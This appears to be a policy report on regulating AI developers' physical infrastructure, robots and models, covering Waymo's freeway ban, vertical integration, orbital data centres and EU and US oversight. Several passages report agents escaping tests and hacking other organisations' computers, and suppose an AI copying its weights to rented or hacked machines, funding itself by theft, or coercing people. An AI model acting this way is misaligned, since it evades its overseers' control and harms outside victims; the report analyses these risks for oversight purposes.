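The US has no general system of permits for industrial robots. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has no specific standard for them either. It relies on rules about guarding machines and on employers' general duty to remove serious known hazards. Employers must report a worker's death within eight hours, and an amputation or a hospital admission within 24. They usually don't have to report that a robot nearly hit someone.

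OSHA can fine an employer, but it normally needs a federal court order to stop a machine that puts workers in imminent danger. California's workplace agency, Cal/OSHA, can itself forbid the use of a machine that is an imminent hazard to employees, and attach a notice to it. It could use this power to stop a humanoid robot that tends to swing its arms at people. But workplace law protects workers, so it gives regulators much less power over a data centre that robots maintain without people.

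The European Union acts earlier, through a new Machinery Regulation that applies from 20 January 2027. Before a manufacturer sells a machine or puts it into service, it must assess the machine's risks, document its design and declare that it meets safety requirements. The rules cover mobile machines that work without a driver, and require protection against hacking and accidental changes to safety software. They also apply to machines a company builds for its own use, so a developer couldn't avoid them by keeping its robots in its own European factory, although research machines used temporarily in laboratories are exempt.

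Manufacturers assess most machines themselves, but an independent body has to examine a robot's safety system if that system uses machine learning and can change its own behaviour. It is less clear how this rule applies to a model that stops learning before the robot goes into service. A developer can probably avoid the outside examination by leaving safety to a conventional controller. That seems a reasonable incentive, since such a controller is easier to test, but then no outsider has to examine the model that chooses what the robot does.

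There is also no finished safety standard specifically for humanoids. The main international standard for industrial robots, revised in 2025, was written mostly for robots that stay upright when they lose power. Experts are preparing another, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance actively. Until it is finished, companies can keep humanoids away from people, as the American maker Agility Robotics did in the first commercial deployments of its Digit robot. Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them, but an insurer or a large customer may refuse a robot that doesn't meet them.

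Recalls come last, after a product has reached its buyers. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission could seek a recall of a dangerous home robot, though it usually negotiates with the manufacturer and needs lengthy proceedings to force one. It cannot seek a recall of a machine that a company built for its own factory. A recall of a modern robot may also involve only a software update.

| Authority or rule | What it covers | Before or after use | How it can intervene |
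|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA | Hazards to workers in most US workplaces | Mostly after | Fines; a court order in cases of imminent danger |
| Cal/OSHA | Hazards to workers in California | Mostly after | Can forbid the use of a machine directly |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Machines sold or put into service in the EU | Before, usually by self-assessment | Authorities can restrict or withdraw unsafe machines |
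| ISO 25785-1 (in preparation) | Industrial robots that must balance | Before, if a buyer or regulator asks for it | None by itself |
| Consumer product recalls | Robots sold to households | After | Repair, refund or withdrawal |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | Driverless vehicles on public roads | Before and during use | Can restrict, suspend or revoke permits |

### How California took Waymo off the freeways

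Driverless cars are robots too, and California has gone furthest in regulating them. On 5 November 2026, three cars operated by Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, drove into a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. In San Francisco, another Waymo tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

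It was the second such interruption in 2026. After similar incidents in May led to a restriction, Waymo made changes and gradually resumed freeway rides from late July. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV acted because cars kept entering construction zones despite those changes. So the DMV had let Waymo return with a fix that didn't work well enough. Waymo must now show that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complicated road conditions.

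Waymo said that nobody had been hurt and no cars had collided, and that it was working with officials to resume the service. It also stopped driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the California order does not apply. It had offered such rides in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026), although other reports put the total number of areas at 15. Waymo still tests on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel and provides more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets.

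Waymo reports that, over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or worse. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covering roughly 50 million miles, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the rate was 76% lower than for human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco.

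These figures don't show that the DMV was wrong. A car can be safer than a human driver on average and still be dangerous in one situation, and workers in a closed lane have little protection from a car that doesn't recognise the closure. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, adds that Waymo's software keeps changing, so miles driven by earlier versions are an imperfect guide to the current one. The ban might cause some crashes if passengers switch to human drivers who crash more often, but it still seems right because Waymo had already had one chance to correct this fault.

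### Why the ban worked

Alphabet's ownership of chips, data centres and an energy developer did not stop California's DMV from restricting Waymo on Highway 101, because Waymo's permit applies to driving on public roads, whoever made the car or its software. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV added a restriction to that permit. It didn't need a court, and it acted six days after the Burlingame incident. In Mississippi, by contrast, months of litigation had not stopped xAI's turbines.

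The DMV could act this precisely only because of rules it adopted on 28 April 2026. Before that, it could suspend or revoke a company's permit but couldn't formally impose anything milder. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) counts only two actions against manufacturers under the old system, one against Pony.ai and one against General Motors' subsidiary Cruise. In August 2023, when Cruise's cars were blocking emergency vehicles, the DMV had to rely on Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily. That October, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet. The DMV took away Cruise's driverless permits after claims that the company had paused its video of the crash before the dragging. Cruise never got them back, and General Motors later ended the service.

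The new rules let the DMV limit how many cars a company runs and where, when, how fast and in what weather they drive. A regulator that can ban freeway driving without shutting down a company's whole business is more likely to act than one that can't. Waymo also had less reason to fight, since it could keep most of its service running.

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) requires companies to get permits in stages, with 50,000 miles of testing at each stage for ordinary cars. Companies must also make a structured argument that their hardware, software and operations are safe. They must then report crashes, system failures and cars that get stuck in traffic. The DMV added some of these duties because the old ones had failed, leaving it to learn about stuck cars from social media and news reports.

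During a blackout in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Dispatchers called the company 31 times and were once kept on hold for 53 minutes, and the mayor eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive. Companies must now answer emergency officials within 30 seconds. Those officials can order driverless cars out of an area, and companies have to direct their cars to leave within two minutes. This is an unusually clear external check, but it depends on the company relaying the order to its cars.

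Vertical integration may even have helped, because Waymo operates its whole fleet and could take every car off the freeways with one decision. If it had sold the cars to thousands of owners, the DMV would have had to rely on each owner to obey or install an update. Central control is useful to a regulator as long as the company cooperates and its systems still work. It would be much less useful if an AI system had taken over the fleet's controls.

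Police enforcement is weaker. Since July 2026, officers who see a driverless car break a traffic rule have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California’s New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). But the California Assembly Transportation Committee notes that the notice carries no set penalty. The company is supposed to send the notice to the DMV, but the police don't have to, so a company that didn't send it might not get caught.

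### Robots on private land

Factory and data centre robots face less oversight than self-driving cars. In the United States, an owner needs no permit or record of supervised testing to switch one on. The robot works on private land, where police officers and passing drivers won't film its mistakes. An inspector may visit, but usually after an injury or a complaint. Fewer people are at risk than on a freeway, which is a fair reason for lighter rules. Factories have also used robots behind fences for decades without a permit system.

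That reasoning is weaker for general-purpose robots that share one model. A fault in a traditional robot arm endangers whoever is next to it, but a faulty update to a shared model could reach thousands of robots on the same night, and those robots could be holding tools and have access to electrical equipment. Waymo's cars have the same weakness. Three of them drove into the same construction closure on one day.

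A government could borrow from California by requiring permits only for large fleets of mobile robots that share a model, not for every robot arm. It could ask the fleets' operators to report emergency stops and failed tasks as well as injuries. These reports would show, before anyone got hurt, whether a new version of the model was performing worse. The permit could also require a regular test in which an inspector orders a halt and times how long every robot takes to stop, including those that have lost their network connection.

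## One company across the whole stack, and AI systems that might run it

An air permit covers turbines, an export licence covers chips and a driverless-car permit covers cars. The officials who issue them each deal with one layer of the physical stack and rarely need to know about the others. A company that controls several layers can satisfy each official separately without anyone outside the company understanding the whole operation. It may also be able to keep operating if a supplier refuses to serve it.

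### Seven companies compared

In the table below, "owned" means a company builds or controls a layer itself, and "co-designed" means it shares the design work with a partner. "Contracted" means another company provides the layer under a long agreement, and "bought" means an ordinary purchase. Most companies use a mix of these arrangements.

| Company | Accelerators | Chip manufacturing | Data centres | Electricity | Robots |
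|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Co-designed (TPU); some bought | Contracted | Owned | Partly owned (Intersect), partly contracted | Owned (Waymo's fleet); others with partners |
| SpaceX, xAI and Tesla | Bought for data centres | Contracted; owned if Terafab succeeds | Owned | Owned turbines; some grid power bought | Owned (Optimus) |
| OpenAI | Co-designed (Jalapeño); bought for training | Contracted | Contracted | Contracted | Owned, still in development |
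| Anthropic | Bought or rented; co-design planned | Contracted, if its chip goes ahead | Contracted | Contracted; owned generators on order | None announced |
| Meta | Co-designed (MTIA); mostly bought | Contracted | Owned | Contracted, partly through utilities | Bought, for research |
| Amazon | Owned design (Trainium); some bought | Contracted | Owned | Contracted | Owned |
| Microsoft | Owned design (Maia); mostly bought | Contracted | Mostly owned | Contracted | None announced |

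Alphabet has the most layers that already work together, from its TPUs to its driverless cars. Elon Musk's companies span more layers, since SpaceX has rockets and the Starlink satellite network. xAI's three data centres around Memphis will need nearly two gigawatts of power, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. But Musk's companies buy the accelerators for those data centres, and Tesla and SpaceX are separate companies, even though Musk runs both.

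OpenAI and Anthropic influence many layers of the stack but own few of them. They also depend on other companies' ability to borrow. Oracle runs computers for OpenAI, and Axios reports that S&P Global Ratings has cut Oracle's credit rating to one step above junk because of its data centre spending.

None of the seven makes its own leading accelerators, so all of them could lose their supply of new chips. They differ much more in whether an outsider could switch off the chips they already have.

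### Losing the last outside check

Suppose a developer rents its data centre, buys electricity from a utility and uses Nvidia's chips. An investigator could estimate how much computing it does from the cloud company's records, the utility's readings or Nvidia's sales. The three estimates should roughly agree, so a false one would stand out. If the developer moves to its own data centre, the investigator can still compare the developer's logs with the power readings and chip sales. Once the developer also generates its own power and designs its own chips, the investigator may have no independent figure to check the logs against, unless a gas company or a foundry provides one.

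Outsiders lose the ability to stop the machines in a similar way. Even if a developer has its own chips, a landlord can still take back the building or a utility can cut the power. One outsider who can switch off the machines is enough, so the early steps towards independence change fairly little. Removing the last such outsider changes a great deal, even if that step looks no bigger than the others.

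A developer can also withstand a supplier's refusal without owning the whole stack, as long as it has enough capacity to keep going until it finds another supplier. Jalapeño gives OpenAI some of this protection, and Anthropic gets it by using several suppliers.

Much of what outsiders know about AI hardware comes from deals between companies. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to trace links among about 9,700 organisations. They acknowledge that public documents leave out private deals. Chips that a company makes for itself involve no deal. The research group Epoch AI, which estimates chip sales from financial reports and company disclosures, faces the same gap. Aguirre noted in 2024 that information about Google's TPUs was more restricted than that about Nvidia's GPUs.

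Aguirre also points to research finding that vertically integrated companies can evade tax more easily. When one company sells to another, both have a record of the sale, and a tax inspector can check one against the other. There is much less research on whether vertical integration also makes it easier to evade rules on reporting computing power.

### Arguments for and against integration

*Horizontal and Vertical Integration*, an essay by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, makes the clearest case against vertical integration. It argues that companies at the same layer should merge or cooperate, because having fewer competitors reduces the pressure to race. But it also argues that no company should control several layers, because independent suppliers might be the only ones able to slow it down. Competition law usually does the opposite, treating vertical mergers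 fairly leniently and mergers between competitors strictly. AI Impacts thinks the usual approach suits technologies where faster progress is clearly good, but not those that could threaten humanity's survival.

The essay describes a hypothetical industry in which one company makes all the GPUs, another maintains the operating systems, a third collects data, a fourth trains basic models and a fifth adapts them for use. Any of the five could become alarmed and slow the others down, since the others would have no alternative to it. AI Impacts doesn't expect that any one of them could stop progress completely.

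If each of the five companies had a 10% chance of refusing to take part in something dangerous, and they decided independently, the chance of at least one refusal would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If one company ran all five layers, it would be 10%. This difference depends heavily on each layer having a single supplier. If each layer had three interchangeable suppliers, all three would have to refuse to block the project, and the chance of that happening in at least one layer would be about 0.5%, even without any vertical integration. For Anthropic, accelerators and cloud computing already look more like the three-supplier case, while chip manufacturing is closer to AI Impacts' example.

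The 10% figure is invented and probably too high, given how little suppliers have done so far about the safety of the models they support. If the figure were 1%, integration would reduce the chance of a refusal from about 5% to 1%. That loss is small compared with what a regulator with legal powers could add. A refusal could also delay a careful developer while a careless competitor goes ahead.

By AI Impacts' reasoning, the industry is moving in a bad direction on both counts, because several large companies are building their own stacks and so keep competing while needing one another less. They still do a lot of business together. Anthropic, for example, relies on Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX.

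On the other hand, Aguirre suggests that integrated companies could adopt common standards faster, including monitors and shutdown mechanisms inside chips. A company that designs the chip, runs the data centre and trains the model can make these changes without negotiating with anyone else.

However, much of that speed comes from there being few companies at one layer. If Nvidia added a monitor to its next accelerator, hundreds of customers would get it, and none of them would need to be integrated. An integrated company would also be monitoring itself.

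A better argument for integration is that it makes responsibility clearer. Cen and colleagues note that responsibility becomes fragmented when many organisations build a system together. A company that controlled every layer would have nobody else to blame for an accident. This would help courts after an accident but not people trying to prevent one.

Aguirre also raises the possibility of unbundling, which some governments have used to separate electricity networks from power plants and railway tracks from trains. For AI, it could mean requiring a separate company to run a developer's data centres. That would restore records kept independently of the developer, but the company would still need a legal duty to report what it saw.

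### Data centres in orbit

SpaceX wants to put solar-powered data centres in space. It needed permission from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites to use radio frequencies. On 30 January 2026, SpaceX applied to operate up to one million satellites at altitudes from 500 kilometres upwards (FCC public notice, 2026).

On 25 November the FCC approved part of the plan, now called Starmind, and deferred a decision on the rest (EconoTimes, *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan*, 2026). SpaceX must have its first unit in orbit by November 2033 and complete the constellation by November 2040 (Neenan, *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*, 2026). To launch a million satellites by then, it would have to average nearly 200 a day, starting now.

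The approval also restricts which frequencies SpaceX may use and requires safeguards against interference. CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* notes continuing doubts about whether the plan is technically feasible and how much it would crowd the orbits. Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, publicly disputed the plan after SpaceX filed it, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *SpaceX FCC filing to launch up to 1M LEO satellites*.

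SpaceX will also need launch licences from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can ground a rocket after an accident, as it did with SpaceX's Falcon 9 for about two weeks in July 2024. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires governments to authorise and continually supervise what their companies do in space. An orbital data centre would therefore need more federal permission than a campus in Texas, but the licences deal with matters such as radio interference, debris and launch safety, and do not depend on which models the computers will run.

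No utility, gas company or landlord could cut off the satellites once they were in orbit, and no inspector could visit them. One company could own the rockets, the satellites, the network and the models. Outsiders would have most influence over launches, because SpaceX would presumably have to replace broken satellites instead of repairing them. The FAA could delay the replacements but couldn't switch off a satellite in orbit. A regulator could order SpaceX to switch one off, but that would work only if SpaceX obeyed and still controlled the satellite.

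### What would fail first if suppliers withdrew

An AI campus depends constantly on outside suppliers. The table gives rough estimates of how soon the loss of each one would cause serious trouble if they all stopped serving the campus on the same day.

| What the campus loses | When the trouble starts | What could delay it |
|---|---|---|
| Grid power | Within minutes | Backup generators, or a power plant on the site |
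| Gas or diesel | Within hours for piped gas, a day or more for stored diesel | Larger fuel stores; solar panels and batteries for part of the load |
| Internet connection | At once for customers, but the computers keep running | Private cables or satellites |
| Maintenance staff | Within hours for a large training run, days or weeks for other work | Spare machines and automatic recovery |
| Spare parts | Within months | A large stock |
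| New accelerators | Within a year or two, as competitors move ahead | Chips in storage |

Large training runs are fragile because thousands of accelerators work in step, and one failure can interrupt them all. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report by Lablup, a Korean company that makes software for managing AI clusters, cites Meta's 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 405B on up to 16,384 accelerators, or about one every three hours. It also cites an estimate of one failure every half hour for a cluster of 100,000.

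Software can fix some of these problems without human help. On a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200s, Lablup's system tried to restart interrupted training jobs automatically and succeeded in 4 of 12 cases (33%), compared with 12.5% when people did it by hand. The cluster also had a storage problem that appeared only when about 60 servers worked together. Five organisations, including Nvidia and the storage company VAST Data, had to pool their data to find the cause. A developer that owned its whole stack would need all of that expertise in-house.

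Running a finished model is less fragile, since a broken server usually affects only the copies on it. Without repairs, the share of accelerators still working after *t* years is roughly:

*S* = *e*^(−*λt*)

Here *λ* is the number of failures per accelerator per year, and published figures vary widely. Gulf News' *AI's $400-billion problem* gives an annual failure rate of 9%, from Meta's study of its Llama training. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses about 0.3 failures a year, based on the Titan supercomputer, whose GPUs lasted 2.8 years on average. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware failures, cites a failure rate of 2–5% a month at IBM, where many of the failures needed repair by the vendor.

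| Failure rate | Still working after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% a year (Meta) | 91% | 76% | 64% |
| 0.3 a year (Titan) | 74% | 41% | 22% |
| 2% a month (IBM, low) | 79% | 49% | 30% |
| 5% a month (IBM, high) | 55% | 17% | 5% |

The higher rates may be too pessimistic, because some failures affect other parts or go away after a reset. The blogger Goedecke points out that Google says it has eight-year-old TPUs in full use. Goedecke also cites the head of Amazon's cloud business, who said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with Nvidia's A100, a chip introduced in 2020. But those companies have technicians and spare parts.

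Companies already need spare capacity to cope with failures. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) used two and a half years of records from a research cluster to project that large systems would need 5–20% more GPUs than the work requires. If a campus had 20% extra and couldn't replace the ones that failed, the surplus would run out in about seven months at Titan's failure rate, or two years at 9% a year.

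Even at IBM's higher failure rate, 100,000 accelerators would take more than 12 years to dwindle to 50, which might still be enough to run one copy of a model. The power and cooling equipment would almost certainly fail long before that. Fortune's *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (2026) reports that rapid swings in demand are wearing out batteries, generators and cooling systems far sooner than expected. The Abilene campus had its long outages even with people there to make repairs. An AI system left alone on a campus would therefore need mechanics and electricians much sooner than it needed new chips from TSMC.

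A reckless developer would be in a better position, because its staff would stay. With its own power plant, a fuel supply and a good stock of parts, it could probably run existing models for months or even years. Outsiders who want to stop such a developer quickly therefore have to cut off its power or fuel.

Suppliers are unlikely to withdraw together unless a government organises it. Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "Off Switch", their term for the capacity to halt AI. It would be easier to build while developers still need many outsiders.

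### When AI helps to build its own hardware

AI systems could need fewer people if they helped to design chips and controlled the robots that build and maintain data centres. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a paper for the research organisation Forethought, describes three feedback loops: AI improving AI software, AI improving chip technology, and AI increasing chip production. The software loop has the shortest delay, since a developer can copy a better program immediately, while a new chip has to be manufactured and more production may require new factories. Parts of the hardware loops already exist. OpenAI's models helped to design the Jalapeño chip, and the company wants its robots to help build data centres, but people still do most of the work in between.

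In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) consider what would happen if robots could take over physical work too. They expect AI to begin by directing human workers, for example through phones with cameras and microphones. They estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Better workers would double output, better-run firms would triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs would double it again. Robots would then replace the workers and build more robots. Much later, very small machines might do the building.

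Davidson and Hadshar think the number of robots could at first double in about a year, based on two estimates. Each year, American factories produce goods worth about half the value of their buildings and equipment, which suggests a doubling time of two years. They reduce this to a year or less because AI could run the factories better. For the second estimate, they imagine a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does work worth $240,000 a year, six times what a manual worker earns, so it would pay for itself in five months. After adding the cost of building new factories quickly and subtracting the cost of the human mental work that AI would replace, they again arrive at about a year.

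They also expect the growth to speed up as robots become cheaper to make. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings in the number of robots, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three 18 months and the three after that nine months. The total time would never exceed six years, however many doublings there were, so physical limits would have to end the process.

The timeline depends heavily on the starting number of robots. Growing from 10,000 humanoids to 100 million takes a little over 13 doublings. If growth doesn't speed up, that would take about 13 years at one doubling a year, 27 at one every two years, and 80 at one every six years, which is how long the world's stock of robots most recently took to double. Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note and acknowledge that some other kind of machinery could delay the whole expansion. Their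 factory calculation is especially generous, since most factories make cars, food or medicines and can't easily switch to making robots and more factories.

Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about how soon AI could do without humans. Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died. In January 2026, Cotra thought this might happen within five years and was more likely than not within ten. In their *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Lee gives it less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years, with a median estimate of 50 years.

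Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about robots. Cotra thinks that robots' weak point is their intelligence, which is improving quickly. Lee thinks that their bodies are also far behind, especially their hands, and that a robot whose elbow wears out after a week can't replace a person. Lee also expects companies to automate 95–99% of a job and keep a person for the rest, because that is cheaper. The remaining tasks are spread around the world, from mines in Chile to crawl spaces full of cables, so they would still require many people.

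Chip factories are another obstacle. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity could need decades to restart the factories, because so much of the necessary knowledge isn't written down. Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on that knowledge, and that a capable system could learn by trial and error. Cotra also expects AI companies to integrate vertically if their suppliers automate too slowly, which would make Terafab and similar projects part of the path to self-sufficiency.

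Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them, and Lee agrees. This dependence gives some protection against an AI system that wanted to get rid of humanity, because the system would lose its own electricity supply, as AI Impacts argues in another essay. It gives less protection against a system that wanted control, which could keep people working for it through pay, deception or threats. Cotra worries about the point when such a system would need only a few thousand people, because it could find or coerce that many much more easily.

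Automation could weaken human control even if no AI system tried to seize it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they can't function without human labour. Companies that keep strict human oversight may lose to competitors that hand more decisions to AI. A government that got most of its tax revenue from AI companies would also have less reason to listen to its citizens, and perhaps less reason to restrict those companies.

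The argument applies fairly directly to the physical stack. Employees who build and maintain data centres can refuse tasks, strike or talk to journalists. Microsoft's employees were among those who pressed it over its work for the Israeli military. A company whose robots did all the building and maintenance would no longer face that check, even if it still bought its chips and electricity from others.

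Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge, though, that needing human labour has never guaranteed good behaviour. Governments that depended on their people have still enslaved and murdered them. People could also use ownership, taxes and regulation to keep legal control of companies that no longer needed their labour. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. A shortage of chips or power, or a public backlash, could interrupt it, but this is less likely if the companies have already secured their own chips and power.

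### Running on somebody else's machines

An AI system wouldn't need robots or its own power plant to escape its developer's control. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. A more capable system might copy its weights to computers it rented under a false name or broke into. If it needed 50 accelerators at $2 an hour each, the rent would be about $880,000 a year, which it might be able to earn or steal.

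Such a system would not depend on its developer's stack. Other companies would provide its electricity, mechanics and spare parts, because they would be serving thousands of ordinary customers from the same buildings.

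## Oversight aimed at the developer itself

A government can question the company that trained a model, fine it or forbid it to sell the model, no matter who owns the hardware. The developer's landlord and utility can't stop a model once it is running on someone else's machines. Government checks should therefore survive vertical integration better than checks by suppliers. They still have to pass the same four-part test: the overseer must be able to see the activity, have the power to stop it, have a reason to act and be independent.

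### What the European Commission can now do

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Every company that puts one on the European market must document it. If a model could cause harm on a very large scale, which the Act calls "systemic risk", the company must also test it, assess and reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

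The Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, which it does through its AI Office. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's sale or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its yearly worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's mid-2026 rate of revenue, the maximum fine would be about $1.4 billion, some 30 times what xAI could owe for a year of running its turbines without permits.

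No chip supplier, landlord or utility can examine a model in this way. The Commission is also legally responsible for enforcing the Act, and it doesn't earn more when a developer grows. It has less power to stop a developer from using a model. Withdrawing a model from the European market would cost the developer a lot of money, which gives it a strong reason to obey, but it could keep running the model in Texas. If the developer used the model only inside the company, there might be no sale to forbid. The Act's articles on general-purpose models also cover only documents and access to the model, not visits to a data centre to count the chips.

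### The training threshold and who can confirm it

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must tell the Commission within two weeks of a model passing that threshold, or of learning that one will. The Commission can also put a model below the threshold in this category, and a developer can argue that a model above it doesn't belong there.

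For most language models, a developer can estimate the number of operations, *C*, from the design of the model:

*C* ≈ 6 × *n* × *d*

Here *n* is the number of weights and *d* is the number of tokens in the training data. The model does about two operations per weight to process a token, and training takes about four more to work out how to adjust it. If the model uses only some of its weights for each token, only those count. A model with 200 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training data needs 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is over the threshold. With half as many weights, it needs 9 × 10²⁴, which is just under. Leading developers rarely publish *n* or *d*, so outsiders can't easily check the total.

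Alternatively, an outsider can estimate computation from the hardware, as a cloud provider could from its billing records. For example, 4,000 H100s running at 34% of their peak speed for 90 days do about 10²⁵ operations. The estimate requires the number of chips, their peak speed, the percentage of that speed they achieve and how long they run. An outsider has fewer sources for these figures when the developer uses its own chips.

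| Figure | Nvidia chips in a rented cluster | The developer's own chips in its own data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Nvidia's sales records and the provider's bills | The foundry or packaging firm knows how many it made, but not how many the developer used for this model |
| Peak speed of each chip | Nvidia's published figures, which any customer can test | The developer's figures, unless it lets somebody test a chip |
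| Share of that speed achieved | The developer's logs, with a rough check from the provider's power readings | The developer's logs |
| Time in use | The provider's bills | The developer's logs, with a rough check from a utility or gas company if one supplies the site |

Custom chips also make the total harder to determine. The Act counts work that improves a model before its release, including fine-tuning and producing artificial training data. An inference chip such as OpenAI's Jalapeño could serve customers during the day and produce training data at night. Even a reliable meter on every chip would measure only the chips' combined computation, and the developer would have to say how much of it was for training.

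The missing outside sources hardly matter for the best-known models. A training run of 10²⁶ operations is ten times the threshold, and a developer would gain little by denying what everyone already assumes. The Commission can also fine a company for giving it false information. The gap matters more for models the public has never heard of, or for any future law that caps computing and so gives developers a reason to underreport. Outsiders have had this difficulty with Google, which trains its models on its own TPUs, since before the Act existed.

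### A dispute over tests that went wrong

The Commission's new powers may soon face a serious test, because agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' computers in the summer of 2026. In October, the Commission asked both companies for more detail, including whether any victims were in the EU. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites people who told Bloomberg that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

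The companies may be able to argue that the Act doesn't apply, because it exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers were already contesting how far the Act reaches, since the agents escaped during tests. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could respond by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research.

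The Commission has some support for this view. Its July 2025 guidelines treat a model's life cycle as beginning with its main training run, long before any sale, and the duty to manage systemic risk covers the whole life cycle. The Act's exemption also does not cover tests in real-world conditions. An agent that breaks into a real company's computers is certainly acting in the real world, although a court might decide that this rule covers only tests planned for real-world conditions.

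Whether the exemption applies may depend largely on which models were involved. If Europeans could already use the same models, the companies would struggle to argue that the tests came before the models reached the market. If the models were new and existed only inside the laboratories, the exemption seems to fit well. That would expose a large gap in the law, because a model can be dangerous before its release, when there are no customers to notice if it misbehaves.

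The inquiry is also slow for an emergency power. OpenAI disclosed its incident in July, and about five months later, in early December, there was still no formal investigation, whereas California acted against Waymo in six days. The Commission also had to ask for details of incidents that the companies had already announced. An outside organisation attacked by an agent may notice and complain, but if an agent misbehaves entirely inside its developer's own systems, the Commission probably has to rely on the developer to report it.

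### The White House accord

No American authority has powers as broad as the Commission's. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus among lawmakers on safety frameworks, which are published documents in which a developer explains how it assesses and handles dangerous capabilities. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish these frameworks and report critical safety incidents. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, but the law gives it no general power to halt a model.

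At the federal level, developers have made promises instead. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both run very large data centres and design their own accelerators.

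The companies have since agreed that by 31 December 2026 each should form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. They should also announce how they will introduce controls to stop models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways". Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies promised only that they "will aim" to have an independent committee of each company's board meet by the same date to review compliance.

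Unlike an export licence or an air permit, these commitments are about how AI systems behave, and the controls should prevent incidents like the agents' escape during testing. If the company gives an auditor access to its logs and models, the auditor could also see more than any supplier does. With records from the chips and the power plant, it could make some of the comparisons that outsiders can no longer make once a developer supplies itself. But an auditor hired to monitor model safety might not ask for those records.

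Under these terms, the auditor cannot stop a model, and it works for the company it audits. Companies choose and pay their financial auditors too, but the law requires those audits, and regulators inspect the firms that do them. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), called the accord nonbinding. Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

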